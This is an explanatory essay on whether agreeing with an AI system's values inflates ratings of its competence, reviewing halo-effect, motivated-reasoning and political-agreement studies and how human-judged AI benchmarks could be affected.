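# Does Agreeing with an AI's Values Make It Seem More Competent?

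## What it means to judge an AI's competence, and where values can enter

Companies choose which AI system to buy, researchers rank the systems, and users decide which one to keep using. Most of these judgments concern how well a system does some task. But many systems also answer questions about politics, morals and public policy, and the person judging may or may not agree with the answers. Psychologists have long known that people's impression of one trait in a person affects how they judge that person's other traits. Someone who shares an AI system's values might therefore rate it as more skilled, even at a task that has nothing to do with values.

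Suppose two raters each ask the same chatbot for a one-page summary of a water utility's forty-page budget report, and both receive identical summaries. Earlier in the session, the chatbot had argued for stricter gun laws, which the first rater supports and the second opposes. The first rater gives the summary 8 out of 10 and the second gives it 6. The gap may come from their reactions to the gun-law answer, but it may also arise because the second rater marks harder, read more closely, or has a different idea of what a budget summary should contain. We can't tell which from the two scores alone.

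### Competence, trust and warmth

*Value agreement* is the match between a rater's moral, political or policy views and the views a system expresses or the rater believes it holds. Believed views count because a rater may assume that a chatbot shares its maker's reputed politics without having seen it answer a political question. *Competence* is how well a system does a task, as distinct from how honest, likeable or well-intentioned it seems. *Warmth* is the impression that someone or something is friendly and means well. *Trust* is the willingness to rely on a system, and it draws on both competence and warmth.

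Because of that mixture, a study that measures only trust can't settle the question of competence. A person may refuse to rely on a chatbot because it makes mistakes or because they suspect it slants its answers, and either reason could produce the same low answer to "how much do you trust this system?" If users trust a politically congenial chatbot more, the whole difference could come from their view of its intentions. The rater who opposes stricter gun laws might even consider the chatbot highly able and, for that reason, refuse to use it for a policy brief. Evidence about competence has to come from ratings of the work itself, or from choices where the rater's potential gain depends only on the quality of the work.

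### The halo effect and motivated reasoning

The *halo effect* is the tendency of a general impression, or a judgment of one trait, to shift judgments of other traits. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike described it in 1920, using ratings that military officers had given their men. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, reports some of the figures. When one judge rated 137 aviation cadets, intelligence scores had a correlation of 0.58 with scores for leadership, 0.51 with physique and 0.64 with character (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Eight judges also rated the same men on general ability as an officer and on flying, a much more specialised skill, and the correlation between those two ratings averaged 0.67.

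Such figures suggest a halo but cannot prove one, because cadets who had one good quality may really have had more of the others (psychologists call that part of the correlation *true halo*). Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *The Halo Effect*, made this objection to the correlational studies of their day and ran an experiment instead. They filmed two interviews of about seven minutes each with the same Belgian instructor, who spoke English with a marked accent. He was friendly and respectful of his students in one and cold and distrustful in the other. Half of the 118 University of Michigan students saw each version. Most who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The first group split about evenly on whether his accent was appealing or irritating, and the great majority of the second found it irritating.

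The instructor might simply have smiled more in the warm version. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed both films without sound to 34 other students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms about the same in each. The students in the main experiment were also bad at recognizing what had influenced their ratings. Most of those asked said that their liking for the instructor had not affected the other ratings, and those who had seen the cold version tended to believe the reverse, that his looks, manner and accent had made them like him less. If raters of AI systems are no better at noticing such influences, we will learn little by asking them whether a chatbot's politics affected their scores.

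This experiment did not measure competence. A different one, *When You're Hot, You're Hot!*, came closer. Participants who had heard beforehand that a lecturer was warm rated him a more effective teacher than those who had heard he was cold. A 1974 study by Landy and Sigall, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, is closer still to evaluating an AI's output. Male students gave an essay substantially higher marks when they believed an attractive woman had written it than when they believed an unattractive woman had. They had the whole essay and could have judged it on its merits, so this differs from a milder kind of halo, in which people use what they know about someone to guess what they don't. Someone who guesses at a chatbot's coding skill after reading only its opinions shows the milder kind. It is harder to excuse a rater who can read the code and still marks it up or down because of the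 chatbot's opinions.

None of these experiments varied value agreement. They show that an irrelevant impression can affect judgments of skill or finished work, but they leave open whether shared politics is such an impression.

Wishes can distort a rating too. *Motivated reasoning* is weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants rather than the one best supported. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) reviewed the research and distinguished the goal of being accurate from the goal of reaching a particular answer. People with the second goal search their memory for beliefs and rules that favour the answer they want, and they do not notice that the search is biased. But on Kunda's account they need a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and when they cannot build one, they often accept the unwelcome conclusion.

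That limit suggests that a rater's politics should matter most when the quality of the work is open to dispute. The opponent of stricter gun laws who wants the chatbot to be bad at its job needs a flaw to point to. He could find a missing table, a clumsy sentence or a doubtful emphasis in a budget summary, but nothing to fault in an arithmetic answer that is plainly right. The halo effect doesn't require such a wish, since a pleasant impression can colour the next judgment of a rater who does not care how the chatbot does. In practice, the halo effect and motivated reasoning are hard to tell apart. Kunda notes that critics in the 1970s could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning without motives, because a conclusion that suits people often also fits what they already believed.

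### The agreement premium

A simple equation separates the influences on a score without taking a side on their psychology:

rating = constant + *b* × actual performance + *g* × agreement + error

The constant is a baseline. The coefficient *b* is the number of points a rating rises for each unit of real quality. Agreement is 1 if the rater shares the system's values and 0 if not, though a finer scale would also work. Error covers everything else that affects the rating, such as fatigue or a skipped page. The coefficient *g* is the *agreement premium*, the extra competence rating a system gets from a rater who shares its values, with its actual performance held constant.

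Some invented numbers show why the last condition matters. Suppose performance is the number of the budget report's ten key figures that a summary states correctly, the constant is 1, and *b* is 0.8. A rater who disagrees with the chatbot then gives a summary with seven correct figures 6.6, and one who agrees gives it 6.6 + *g*. Now suppose that people in a survey rate whichever chatbot they already use, and that the more accurate chatbot has more like-minded users. If its summary has nine correct figures and the other chatbot's has seven, its rating will be 1.6 points higher (8.2 against 6.6) even if *g* is zero. An analyst who left performance out of the equation would report those 1.6 points as the effect of agreement. A study can therefore show bias only if it holds actual performance constant.

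The most direct way to measure *g* is to give everyone identical work and vary the views that accompany it. An experimenter could recruit many supporters and opponents of stricter gun laws and show them all the same budget summary. Half of each camp would also see an earlier answer in which the chatbot favors such laws, and the other half would see one in which it opposes them. If supporters' scores average 8 with the first answer and 6 with the second, and opponents' scores show the reverse, the scores follow agreement and *g* is two points. If supporters average 8 and opponents 6 with both answers, the opponents just grade more harshly and *g* is zero. Where identical work is impossible, researchers can measure performance separately and adjust for it, but any difference in quality that their measure misses may be counted in *g*.

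The equation simplifies by treating *g* as the same for good and bad work, whereas Landy and Sigall found that the supposed author mattered most when the essay was relatively poor. It also assumes that performance means the same thing to every rater. Nisbett and Wilson give the example of a football player and a drama student who admire quite different men. Each might rate the men he likes as better looking only because the manner he enjoys and the looks he admires tend to occur together, not because one judgment influences the other. Raters of a budget summary could differ in a similar way if those who favour public spending look for the investment plans and those who oppose it look for the debt. A researcher who counts correct figures has chosen one standard, and may wrongly conclude that a rater who uses another is biased.

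### Which measures depend on human judgment

How much *g* can affect a score depends on how the score is produced. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) observe that a human or an AI must judge the output when an evaluation's criteria aren't defined mathematically and nobody has labelled the right answers beforehand. They distinguish evaluators, who assess a system's output, from annotators, who label a test before any system takes it. Evaluators can reward a system for sharing their politics because they see its output. Annotators' politics can shape the answer key, but they can't favour a particular system this way unless they know which one will take the test.

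Preference leaderboards depend almost entirely on evaluators' judgments. A *preference vote* is a rater's choice of the better of two responses, usually made without a checkable right answer. Carro and colleagues cite Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare responses in this way. A statistical method such as the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into a strength score for each competitor. The format is also used outside chat. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* lists AA-3D, in which models build interactive 3D scenes from a written brief and blind pairwise votes determine their Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. *Blinding* means hiding information from raters that should not affect their score, such as a model's name. Raters still see the response itself. A 3D scene will seldom reveal a political view, but a voter who asks two anonymous chatbots about immigration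 will see what each one answers.

Expert comparisons of professional work are similar in form to these leaderboards, but the raters know the job. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of work from 44 occupations. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly, professionals in the relevant occupation looked at the request and its reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of finished work. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, summarises the result as a win, tie or loss for the model against a human expert.

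The graders weighed correctness, but often also structure, style, format, aesthetics and relevance, and they agreed with one another 71% of the time. The disagreements in the other 29% may all be error in the equation, and would count towards *g* only if they lined up with the graders' values. Perfect agreement would not rule out a premium either, because graders who all shared a system's politics could all overrate its work. Blinding was also incomplete. Patwardhan and colleagues note that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude often wrote in the first person and that Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. A grader who recognised a model could be influenced by beliefs about its politics, even if the work showed no sign of those politics.

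A GDPval score published today may not come from those professionals. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists Artificial Analysis' own version, GDPval-AA v2.1, in which a judge panel compares the outputs for 220 tasks in pairs and the results become Elo ratings. Anyone asking whether shared values affected a GDPval result needs to know which of the two procedures produced it.

Coding tests increasingly measure whether a project's maintainers, who decide what enters its code, would accept a change. For *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released by the coding company Cognition in October, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. The grading method is largely the one that *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) described for the first version. The maintainers set the criteria in advance, give each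 a weight, and decide which ones would block a merge. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Software tests check the criteria that can be tested automatically, and an *AI judge*, a language model that grades the output of other models, assesses qualities such as readability.

One example shows how much judgment this involves. A task in the first version asked for a new function to print all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines directly to the error output. The user would see the same text, but the code failed a blocking criterion because a later change to the function would affect only the first line. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that such grading is subjective. But the subjective part concerns engineering taste, and a code change rarely expresses a view on a political issue such as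 gun laws. A measure can therefore depend heavily on human judgment and still leave little room for value agreement to affect the result. The work in GDPval is more mixed, since a memo for a government office can express a policy position but a spreadsheet of invoices generally cannot.

With automatic scoring, nobody assesses the finished work. Cognition quotes a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding test, to write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a software library for analysing networks. A hidden program compares the new code's results with the original's and then times both, and the replacement must run at least 5,000 times faster on average. People chose the task and the threshold, but no rater's opinion of the model affects the score. Machine-checked proofs rely least on human judgement. The system writes its argument in a formal language such as Lean, and a program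 verifies every step. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem and decide whether the theorem was worth proving.

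## How moral and political agreement changes ratings of people's skill

People rate immoral people as less competent, even though few believe that private morals have much to do with skill at a job. Stellar and Willer (2018), in *Unethical and Inept?*, found this consistently lower rating across six studies with 1,567 participants. They had first asked 98 adults whether knowing that a doctor had cheated on his spouse would help them tell if he was a competent doctor. They asked the same about a waiter who had shoplifted and an engineer who had neglected an elderly parent. Eighty-two percent answered no to all three questions.

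These studies varied how morally a person behaved, not whether raters shared that person's values. Almost everyone disapproves of shoplifting, so the raters did not divide into those who shared the shoplifter's values and those who didn't. But political opponents often consider each other's positions immoral as well as mistaken, so a rater who opposes someone's stand on abortion or immigration may react to it somewhat as they would to theft.

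### Wrongdoing and rated skill

The first study had two parts. In one, 98 students predicted how well an investment banker, a biotechnology researcher and a teacher would do their jobs, on a scale from 0 to 10. Twenty minutes later they read the same descriptions with a new fact about each man's private life. Learning that a man had shoplifted, neglected a parent or cheated on his spouse lowered his rating by 1.17 points on average, while learning of a matching good deed raised it by 0.37. In the other part, 490 students rated how good three men were at their jobs. Those who read about immoral acts gave an average rating of 4.57, and those who read about moral acts gave 7.40. The gap is 1.83 standard deviations, and psychologists usually consider 0.8 large.

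To check whether any unflattering fact would have the same effect, Stellar and Willer told other students that the men had either failed to learn a skill such as swimming or painting, or picked it up quickly. Those ratings differed by only a third of a point (6.29 against 6.63). Shoplifting therefore lowered ratings more than direct evidence of being a slow learner did, although Stellar and Willer acknowledge that stealing is also more extreme than failing to learn to swim.

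In the second study, 150 students, nearly all of them women, read a file about a man who had supposedly taken part in an earlier experiment. In one version two observers reported that he had cheated to win a prize, in another that he had turned down a chance to cheat, and in a third they left no comment. The students rated his competence as a student and employee from 1 to 7. He averaged 4.13 when he was reported to have cheated, 5.14 when there was no comment and 5.18 when he was reported to have refused. Cheating therefore lowered his rating by about a point (1.13 standard deviations), while refusing to cheat barely changed it. The drop remained after adjusting for how much the students liked him, and it was larger for his ability to lead a group or work in a team than for his ability to drive a car. Some students may have reasoned that he cheated because he was bad at the task, which would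 make their lower ratings a reasonable inference.

The third study tested whether immorality lowers ratings of every good trait equally, as early accounts of the halo effect would predict. Participants learned that a man had, for example, taken money from a jar of donations for homeless children or given a large sum to the same cause. They then rated him on 41 positive traits. Competence ratings averaged 3.13 out of 7 for the immoral man and 5.34 for the moral one, a gap of 1.84 standard deviations. Across the list, the man's conduct affected ratings of traits that people consider social more than ratings of traits such as frugality.

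Stellar and Willer explained this pattern in terms of *social intelligence*, the skill of understanding and dealing with other people. People who break moral rules seem not to grasp how others feel or what others will think of them. Since most jobs involve other people, rule-breakers also seem less able to do their jobs.

The fourth study tested this idea with 195 adults, who watched a film of a simple money game. One player gave all of his $10 to a second player, and the experimenter multiplied it by four. The second player then either split the $40 or kept it. Viewers rated the second player's competence at 8.16 out of 10 if he split the money and 5.23 if he kept it, a difference of 1.64 standard deviations. In the statistical analysis, their ratings of his social intelligence explained this gap better than their ratings of his self-control did. However, the social intelligence scale included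 the items "intelligent" and "sophisticated and educated", which are close to competence itself. Viewers also guessed how well he would do at building a tower alone and with three other people. If selfishness lowers ratings because it suggests poor social skills, it should have lowered their guesses more for the group task, but it lowered both by about the same amount.

The last two studies used milder information and found smaller effects. In the fifth, 193 participants saw that a man's coworkers had rated his morality either 7.87 or 2.13 out of 10. Participants who saw the higher score rated his competence at 6.27, compared with 5.28 among those who saw the lower one. Participants' estimates of his social intelligence accounted for this difference, but not reliably once Stellar and Willer adjusted for estimates of his general intelligence.

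In the sixth study, half of the 205 participants also learned that the man's coworkers thought he was highly socially intelligent. Without that information, participants rated the moral man's competence at 6.44 and the immoral man's at 5.56. With it, the ratings were 6.58 and 6.28, a difference that could be due to chance. Stellar and Willer conclude that social intelligence removed the gap, but their test of whether the gap had shrunk was not significant (p = 0.25). The evidence that immoral conduct lowers rated competence is therefore much stronger than the evidence for why it does.

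The people being rated in these studies were all of middling or unknown ability. Stellar and Willer suggest that a person's morality may affect ratings of their skill less when the rater has clear evidence that they are skilled or unskilled.

### When wrongdoers, critics and cold people seem more able

In two studies with 401 participants, *Resurrecting the evil genius* (2022) compared competence ratings of an employee whose wrongdoing was complicated, such as hacking a computer, with ratings of one whose wrongdoing was simple, such as stealing items from a closet. Participants rated the first employee as significantly more competent. This suggests that showing ability in a misdeed can offset some of the penalty for committing it. Because both employees were wrongdoers, the result doesn't show that people would rate a hacker as more competent than an honest colleague.

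Raters can also judge a harsh critic more skilled than a kinder one, even when they find the critic less likeable and the critic's work is worse. In an experiment from the early 1980s, described on the political blog The Dish (2014), the psychologist Teresa Amabile took excerpts from two book reviews by the same *New York Times* reviewer and edited each into a favourable and an unfavourable version. Her 55 students thought the unfavourable reviewer more intelligent and more competent, but less warm. In her 1983 summary of the work, reproduced in the blog post *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent than positive people?*, Amabile reports that this happened even when independent judges had found the favourable review better.

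That finding may not carry over to other kinds of criticism. Kim and Goodman (2023), in *Are Critics More Credible*, found that consumers consider people who write negative online reviews less credible than people who write positive ones, because negative reviews violate consumers' expectations. Consumers may not consider the negative reviewers less clever, though, since a reader could think a reviewer is clever but unfair.

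People sometimes treat warmth and competence as a trade-off. Stellar and Willer describe experiments from 2005 by Charles Judd and colleagues, in which participants who learned that someone was cold expected that person to behave more competently, and vice versa. In Stellar and Willer's own fifth study, a man whose coworkers rated him low on warmth got 6.00 for competence and one rated high got 5.77, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students in *When You're Hot, You're Hot!* thought a warm lecturer was the better teacher, so warmth appears to have no consistent effect on rated skill. People probably take someone's stand on immigration as a sign of morals more than of friendliness, so the morality studies seem the better guide to how agreement on values affects ratings of skill.

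### Political agreement and a task without politics

Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, varied political agreement directly and held performance constant. They recruited American residents online and asked them to learn which coloured shapes were "blaps". The researchers had labelled half of the shapes as blaps at random, so there was nothing to learn. On each shape trial, a participant gave an answer, saw the answer of another supposed participant, and then found out whether each of them was right. On other trials, the participant agreed or disagreed with a political statement, such as that a lower voting age would help get young people interested in politics, and then saw the other person's response.

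The other people were really four algorithms, which Marks and colleagues call sources, each shown with a picture of an animal. Two sources agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements and two on 20%. In each pair, one source was right about 80% of the shapes and the other about 50%, no better than chance. Each source appeared on 20 shape trials and 20 political ones.

Participants then rated each source's competence at identifying blaps on a scale from 0 to 100. Next, they saw 120 new shapes. For each shape, they gave an answer, chose which of two sources to consult, and could change their answer after seeing the source's. The researchers had told them that their bonus would depend on performance, so they had a reason to consult the more accurate source.

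The table shows the mean competence ratings and how often participants chose each source. If participants had no preference, they would have chosen each source 25% of the time.

| Source | Competence, Experiment 1 | Competence, Experiment 2 | Choices, Experiment 1 | Choices, Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar politics, accurate | 75 | 72 | 33% | 33% |
| Similar politics, random | 69 | 67 | 30% | 27% |
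| Different politics, accurate | 63 | 62 | 24% | 23% |
| Different politics, random | 56 | 58 | 13% | 18% |

In Experiment 1, the two like-minded sources averaged 72 and the other two 59.5, an agreement premium of 12.5 points. The two accurate sources, which were right on 80% of the shapes, averaged 69, and the two random ones, which were right on 50%, averaged 62.5, a difference of 6.5 points. In Experiment 2, the agreement premium was 9.5 points and the difference for accuracy was 4.5. Political agreement therefore affected ratings about twice as much as a large difference in accuracy did. In both experiments, participants rated a like-minded source with 50% accuracy above a source with different politics and 80% accuracy.

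Participants' choices of adviser were less lopsided. In Experiment 1 they consulted the like-minded guesser 30% of the time and the accurate source with different politics 24% of the time. In Experiment 2 the figures were 27% and 23%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Only Experiment 1 therefore supports the paper's most striking claim, that people consult the politically like-minded in preference to those with greater expertise. The more modest claim, that like-minded sources attract more requests for advice overall, is supported by both experiments.

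Participants also changed their answers more often after a like-minded source disagreed with them about a shape. In Experiment 1, they did so 62% of the time for the accurate like-minded source and 58% for the accurate source with different politics, compared with 57% for the like-minded guesser and 42% for the guesser with different politics. In Experiment 2, the figures were 58% and 52% for the accurate sources, and 45% and 41% for the guessers. These figures cover only the participants who consulted every source at least once, 70 in Experiment 1 and 75 in Experiment 2. Because participants chose which sources to hear from, the cases in which they consulted each source may also differ in other ways. Zhang and Rand (2023) object in *Sincere or motivated?* that Marks and colleagues therefore cannot isolate the effect of an adviser's politics on how much people follow the advice.

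Participants may have sought out like-minded sources because they thought them better at the task, or because they preferred their company. Marks and colleagues tested this with *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. In both experiments, about two fifths of the effect of political similarity on choice passed through the competence ratings. The rest could reflect a preference for like-minded sources. The effect of similarity on whether participants changed their answers passed entirely through the ratings. However, the researchers did not manipulate the ratings independently. If liking a source raised both its rating and the wish to hear from it, the analysis would wrongly attribute the effect of liking to rated competence.

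Experiment 2 also controlled for the possibility that a source seemed skilled because it gave the same answers about shapes as the participant, since people tend to believe their own answers. In the first experiment, agreement about shapes averaged 50% but varied across participants and sources. In the second, the researchers fixed it at exactly 50% for everyone and told each participant that exactly half of their own answers were right. The agreement premium was slightly smaller but still clear.

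### True halo and illusory halo

In a 1981 review, the psychologist William Cooper contrasted true halo with *illusory halo*, the part of a correlation between ratings that the raters add. Separating the two requires knowing how strongly the qualities are actually correlated, and nobody knew that for Thorndike's cadets.

Marks and colleagues knew the true correlation between a source's politics and its accuracy because they had set it themselves. One of the two like-minded sources was accurate and the other was not, and the same was true of the two sources with different politics, so the true correlation was zero. Yet participants' ratings of how similar a source was to them and how good it was with shapes correlated at 0.37 in Experiment 1 and 0.36 in Experiment 2. Since there was no true halo, all of this correlation was illusory. If both like-minded sources had been right on 80% of the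 shapes and the other two on 50%, a similar correlation in the ratings would not have been evidence of bias.

Some people rate everything highly, which by itself can produce a positive correlation between any two ratings. The mean scores in the table avoid this problem because every participant rated all four sources, so a generous rater raises all four means. A separate question is whether a rational observer could have arrived at the same ratings after only 20 trials with each source.

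Accuracy also slightly increased how similar participants thought a like-minded source was to them. Both like-minded sources agreed with participants on 80% of the political statements, but in Experiment 1 participants rated the accurate one 81 out of 100 for similarity to themselves and the random one 77. The same thing happened in Experiment 2. For the sources with different politics, accuracy made no reliable difference to rated similarity.

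### How far the result extends

Marks and colleagues analysed only participants who could tell which sources resembled them. After the learning stage, each participant answered 12 questions of the form "Who is more similar to you?" and needed at least 11 right to continue. In Experiment 1, 97 of 154 participants passed, and in Experiment 2, 101 of 186 did. In Experiment 2, those who passed had higher incomes and more education than those who failed, and had done better on attention checks.

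Excluding the participants who failed the test is reasonable for learning what happens when people notice that someone shares their politics, but it overstates the effect on a whole population if many people don't notice. If the participants who failed had shown no effect, the average across everyone would have been about 8 points instead of 12.5 in Experiment 1, and about 5 instead of 9.5 in Experiment 2. The test may also have inflated the effect by drawing participants' attention to similarity, since they answered its 12 questions just before rating competence.

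Zhang and Rand come closest to an independent replication. Their 3,206 participants, half Democrats and half Republicans, judged the accuracy of ten nonpolitical news headlines, including one about a cardiologist's warning against the keto diet. Each participant then saw another person's rating and could revise their own. The researchers identified this adviser as either a Republican who had voted for Donald Trump or a Democrat who had voted for Joe Biden. The advice was always good because it matched the average rating of three professional fact-checkers.

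Democrats moved less towards advice from a Republican than from a Democrat, but Republicans responded equally to both. The researchers also asked which party's voters had done better in an earlier round. Democrats tended to name their own side, although the Republicans had been marginally more accurate. Republicans were much less prone to this error. Raising the maximum bonus from one cent to $10 changed neither the Democrats' use of advice nor their stated beliefs, so they seem to have sincerely believed Republicans were worse at the task.

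The result supports Marks and colleagues' finding for only half of the sample. Timing may have contributed to the difference, since Zhang and Rand began collecting data in January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, when a vote for Trump may have mattered unusually strongly to Democrats. The studies also had an important difference in design. Participants in the blap experiments had watched each source succeed or fail, whereas Zhang and Rand's participants at first knew only how the adviser had voted and had to guess how skilled the adviser was. When they later learned that the other party's voters had won 17 of 20 comparisons, they substantially revised their opinion of those voters.

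### Scientists who reveal their values

In *Values disclosures and trust in science*, Hicks and Lobato (2022) tested 988 American adults and did not find that shared values affected trust in a scientist. They were repeating a 2017 experiment in which Kevin Elliott and colleagues found tentative evidence that scientists who disclose their values seem less trustworthy, and that the effect depends on whether the audience shares those values. One might have expected shared values to count for more than in the blap study, because a scientist's audience usually knows less about the quality of the work than the blap participants did.

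Participants saw a slide by a fictional Dr. Riley Spence about bisphenol A, a chemical in many consumer products. The slide named public health, economic growth, or neither as a top national priority, and concluded that the chemical does or does not harm people. Participants rated Spence on 14 pairs of words, such as competent and incompetent. Those who shared Spence's stated priority gave ratings about half a point higher (0.47) on the seven-point scale. But participants of all kinds preferred a scientist who put public health first, and many had that priority themselves. After Hicks and Lobato adjusted for which priority Spence had named, participants who shared it gave ratings only 0.11 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.15 to 0.37. When they applied the same method to Elliott and colleagues' data, the effect of shared values was also not statistically significant.

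The experiment measured trustworthiness rather than competence. Its 14 items cover competence, benevolence and integrity, and Hicks and Lobato averaged them because participants' scores on the three were highly correlated (0.75 to 0.92). Those correlations may reflect a halo effect, since one slide gave participants little basis for telling the three apart. Averaging them could also have hidden an effect on competence alone. The values were also mild, expressed in one line on a slide about a chemical that most people don't argue about, whereas participants in the blap experiments saw each source take a position on 20 political statements. The sample, with 574 liberals and only 248 conservatives, represented American opinion poorly.

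In *Politicized Scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg (2025) used much stronger political signals. In their main experiment, 1,704 Americans each rated five invented scientists from 0 to 10 for credibility. The profiles varied in gender, field, seniority and university, and each included a Twitter biography and a real tweet that marked the scientist as a strong or moderate Democrat, a strong or moderate Republican, or neutral. Respondents rated neutral scientists most credible. Compared with neutral scientists, they rated strong Republicans 39% lower, strong Democrats 11% lower, moderate Republicans 9% lower and moderate Democrats 7% lower. A second sample of 2,000 Americans gave nearly the same results.

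The neutral scientist was rated highest overall because almost nobody penalised neutrality, but each side still preferred its own scientists to the other side's. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic scientists about equally, but rated moderate Republican scientists 18% below neutral ones and strong Republicans 60% below. Republicans rated moderate Democrats 16% below neutral and strong Democrats 26% below. They rated moderate Republicans 3% above neutral but strong Republicans 12% below. The sizes of these differences depend partly on the tweets used, which differed in subject as well as political direction.

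The agreement premium can arise because agreement raises a score or because disagreement lowers it. Marks and colleagues had no politically neutral source, so they could not tell which had happened. Among Alabrese and colleagues' respondents, it was mostly a penalty for disagreement. Similarly, in Stellar and Willer's second study, the cheat's score fell by a point and the honest man's did not rise.

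Journalists showed the penalty too, despite their professional experience with experts. When 135 journalists rated similar profiles, they considered the strong Republican 33% less credible than the neutral scientist. They considered the strong Democrat 5% less credible than the neutral scientist, a difference that could be due to chance. Sixty-two percent of the journalists were liberal, which largely explains the imbalance. On questions about credibility and about featuring the scientist's work, liberal journalists marked Republican scientists down by 42% to 56%, and conservative journalists marked Democrats down by 18% to 28%.

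A follow-up experiment kept the research the same and changed only the political label. Respondents read about an economist whose new paper found that certain policies harm migrants' health. The economist's biography included the phrase "advocate for equality", the phrase "proud patriot", or no political label. Among Democrats, the first label raised credibility by 1.7% and the second lowered it by 8.6%, so most of the gap was again a penalty. Among Republicans, the penalty and the gain were similar in size, with the left-wing label lowering credibility by about 5% and the right-wing label raising it by about as much. Credibility covers both skill and honesty, so some of the change may reflect suspicion that the economist had slanted the findings.

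Bonomi (2024), in *Disagreement Spillovers*, found a similar asymmetry in people's opinions about policy. When he added a position on a social issue to a message about economics, people who disagreed with the social position became more likely to reject the economic one, but people who agreed with it were no more likely to accept the economic one.

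## When agreement is fair evidence of competence and when it is bias

Agreement is fair evidence of a source's competence when the rater is usually right about the subject, because a source that keeps reaching the same answers is probably usually right too. A chemist interviewing a job candidate reasons this way when she compares the candidate's answers with her own. Agreement leads to bias when raters give it more weight than their own accuracy justifies, or treat it as evidence of competence in an unrelated subject.

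### How much one agreement is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief from evidence, shows how much credit for agreement is fair in a simple case. Suppose a source answers a yes-or-no question. The source is either skilled and right 80% of the time, or guessing and right 50% of the time, and the rater considers these equally likely. The rater is 90% sure of their own answer and hasn't yet seen the correct one.

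A skilled source and the rater are both right 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8) and both wrong 2% of the time (0.1 × 0.2), so they agree 74% of the time. A guesser agrees with the rater 50% of the time. Agreement therefore raises the chance that the source is skilled from 50% to about 60% (0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50)). A skilled source disagrees with the rater 26% of the time, so disagreement lowers that chance to about 34% (0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50)).

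The same calculation gives different results for raters who are more or less sure of themselves:

| Rater's confidence in their own answer | Chance the source is skilled, after agreement | Chance the source is skilled, after disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 53% | 47% |
| 90% | 60% | 34% |
| 100% | 62% | 29% |

Overconfident raters give a source too much credit for agreeing with them. A rater who feels 90% sure but should be only 60% sure raises their rating of the source by ten points when three would be fair. The error compounds over many questions. In the shape task, the like-minded sources agreed with participants on about 16 of 20 political statements. That record favours political skill over guessing by about 39 to 1 for a rater who is 90% sure of each answer, but by less than 4 to 1 for one who is 60% sure.

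These figures assume that the rater and the source make their mistakes independently. Two people who read the same newspaper may agree because they both picked up the same error from it, so their agreement is weaker evidence that either is right.

Many of the political statements in the shape task were claims about cause and effect, so participants could reasonably treat agreement as some evidence of political knowledge. But agreement about the shapes was no evidence of skill with them, because participants in the first experiment were right about only 48% of the shapes, no better than chance. That puts them in the top row of the table.

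### After someone reveals the answer

Once raters know the right answer, they can check the source's answer against it. A correct answer multiplies the odds that the source is skilled by 1.6 (0.8 / 0.5), and a wrong one multiplies them by 0.4 (0.2 / 0.5). The rater's own answer is no longer part of the calculation, so agreement with it should not change the odds any further.

In *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise*, Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues (2013) found that people count agreement as evidence of competence even when it is irrelevant. They scanned the brains of 25 people who were following a simulated financial asset. On most trials, participants bet for or against a forecaster, winning $1 if they judged correctly whether the forecaster would be right and losing $1 if they didn't. Photographs of faces represented human forecasters, and abstract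 patterns represented computer algorithms. Each forecaster had a fixed chance of being right, between 30% and 70%, whatever the asset was doing, so only the forecaster's record of hits and misses was relevant.

In the statistical model that best fitted the bets, participants revised their opinion of a forecaster twice on each trial, first when they saw whether the prediction matched their own view and again when they saw the outcome. Participants gave human forecasters substantial credit for correct predictions they probably agreed with, but hardly any for correct predictions they probably disagreed with. Boorman and colleagues had to infer agreement from a model of each participant's beliefs about the asset. That model correctly predicted 80% of participants' own forecasts.

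Agreement did not detectably change how much credit participants gave algorithms for correct predictions. This is only weak reassurance about AI systems, because the algorithms were patterns on a screen with no opinions on anything else, and the difference between people and algorithms barely reached statistical significance. Agreement also affected how participants responded to wrong predictions, and more so for algorithms than for people, although the paper describes the direction of this difference inconsistently.

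Part of the result has a more charitable explanation. Participants didn't know that each forecaster's accuracy was fixed, and Boorman and colleagues suggest that they may have thought the forecasters were also tracking the asset. If an asset has been rising, a forecaster who correctly predicts a fall may just have been lucky. For someone who reasons this way, agreement is informative even after the outcome is known, because it helps separate good judgment from luck. But the researchers had told participants that the algorithms also tracked the asset, so this reasoning doesn't explain why only the human forecasters got extra credit for agreeing. Boorman and colleagues speculate that participants saw the human forecasters as more like themselves.

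The charitable explanation works only where luck affects the outcome. It could excuse a rater for doubting a chatbot's surprising but correct election forecast, but not for doubting a correct sum.

### What 20 trials should have taught participants

In the shape task, participants saw an accurate source get about 16 of 20 shapes right and a random one about 10. If a source is either 80% or 50% accurate, 16 correct answers favour skill by 47 to 1, and 10 correct answers favour guessing by 87 to 1. Each answer that is right instead of wrong multiplies the odds of skill by four (1.6 / 0.4), so the six extra correct answers favour the accurate source by 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1.

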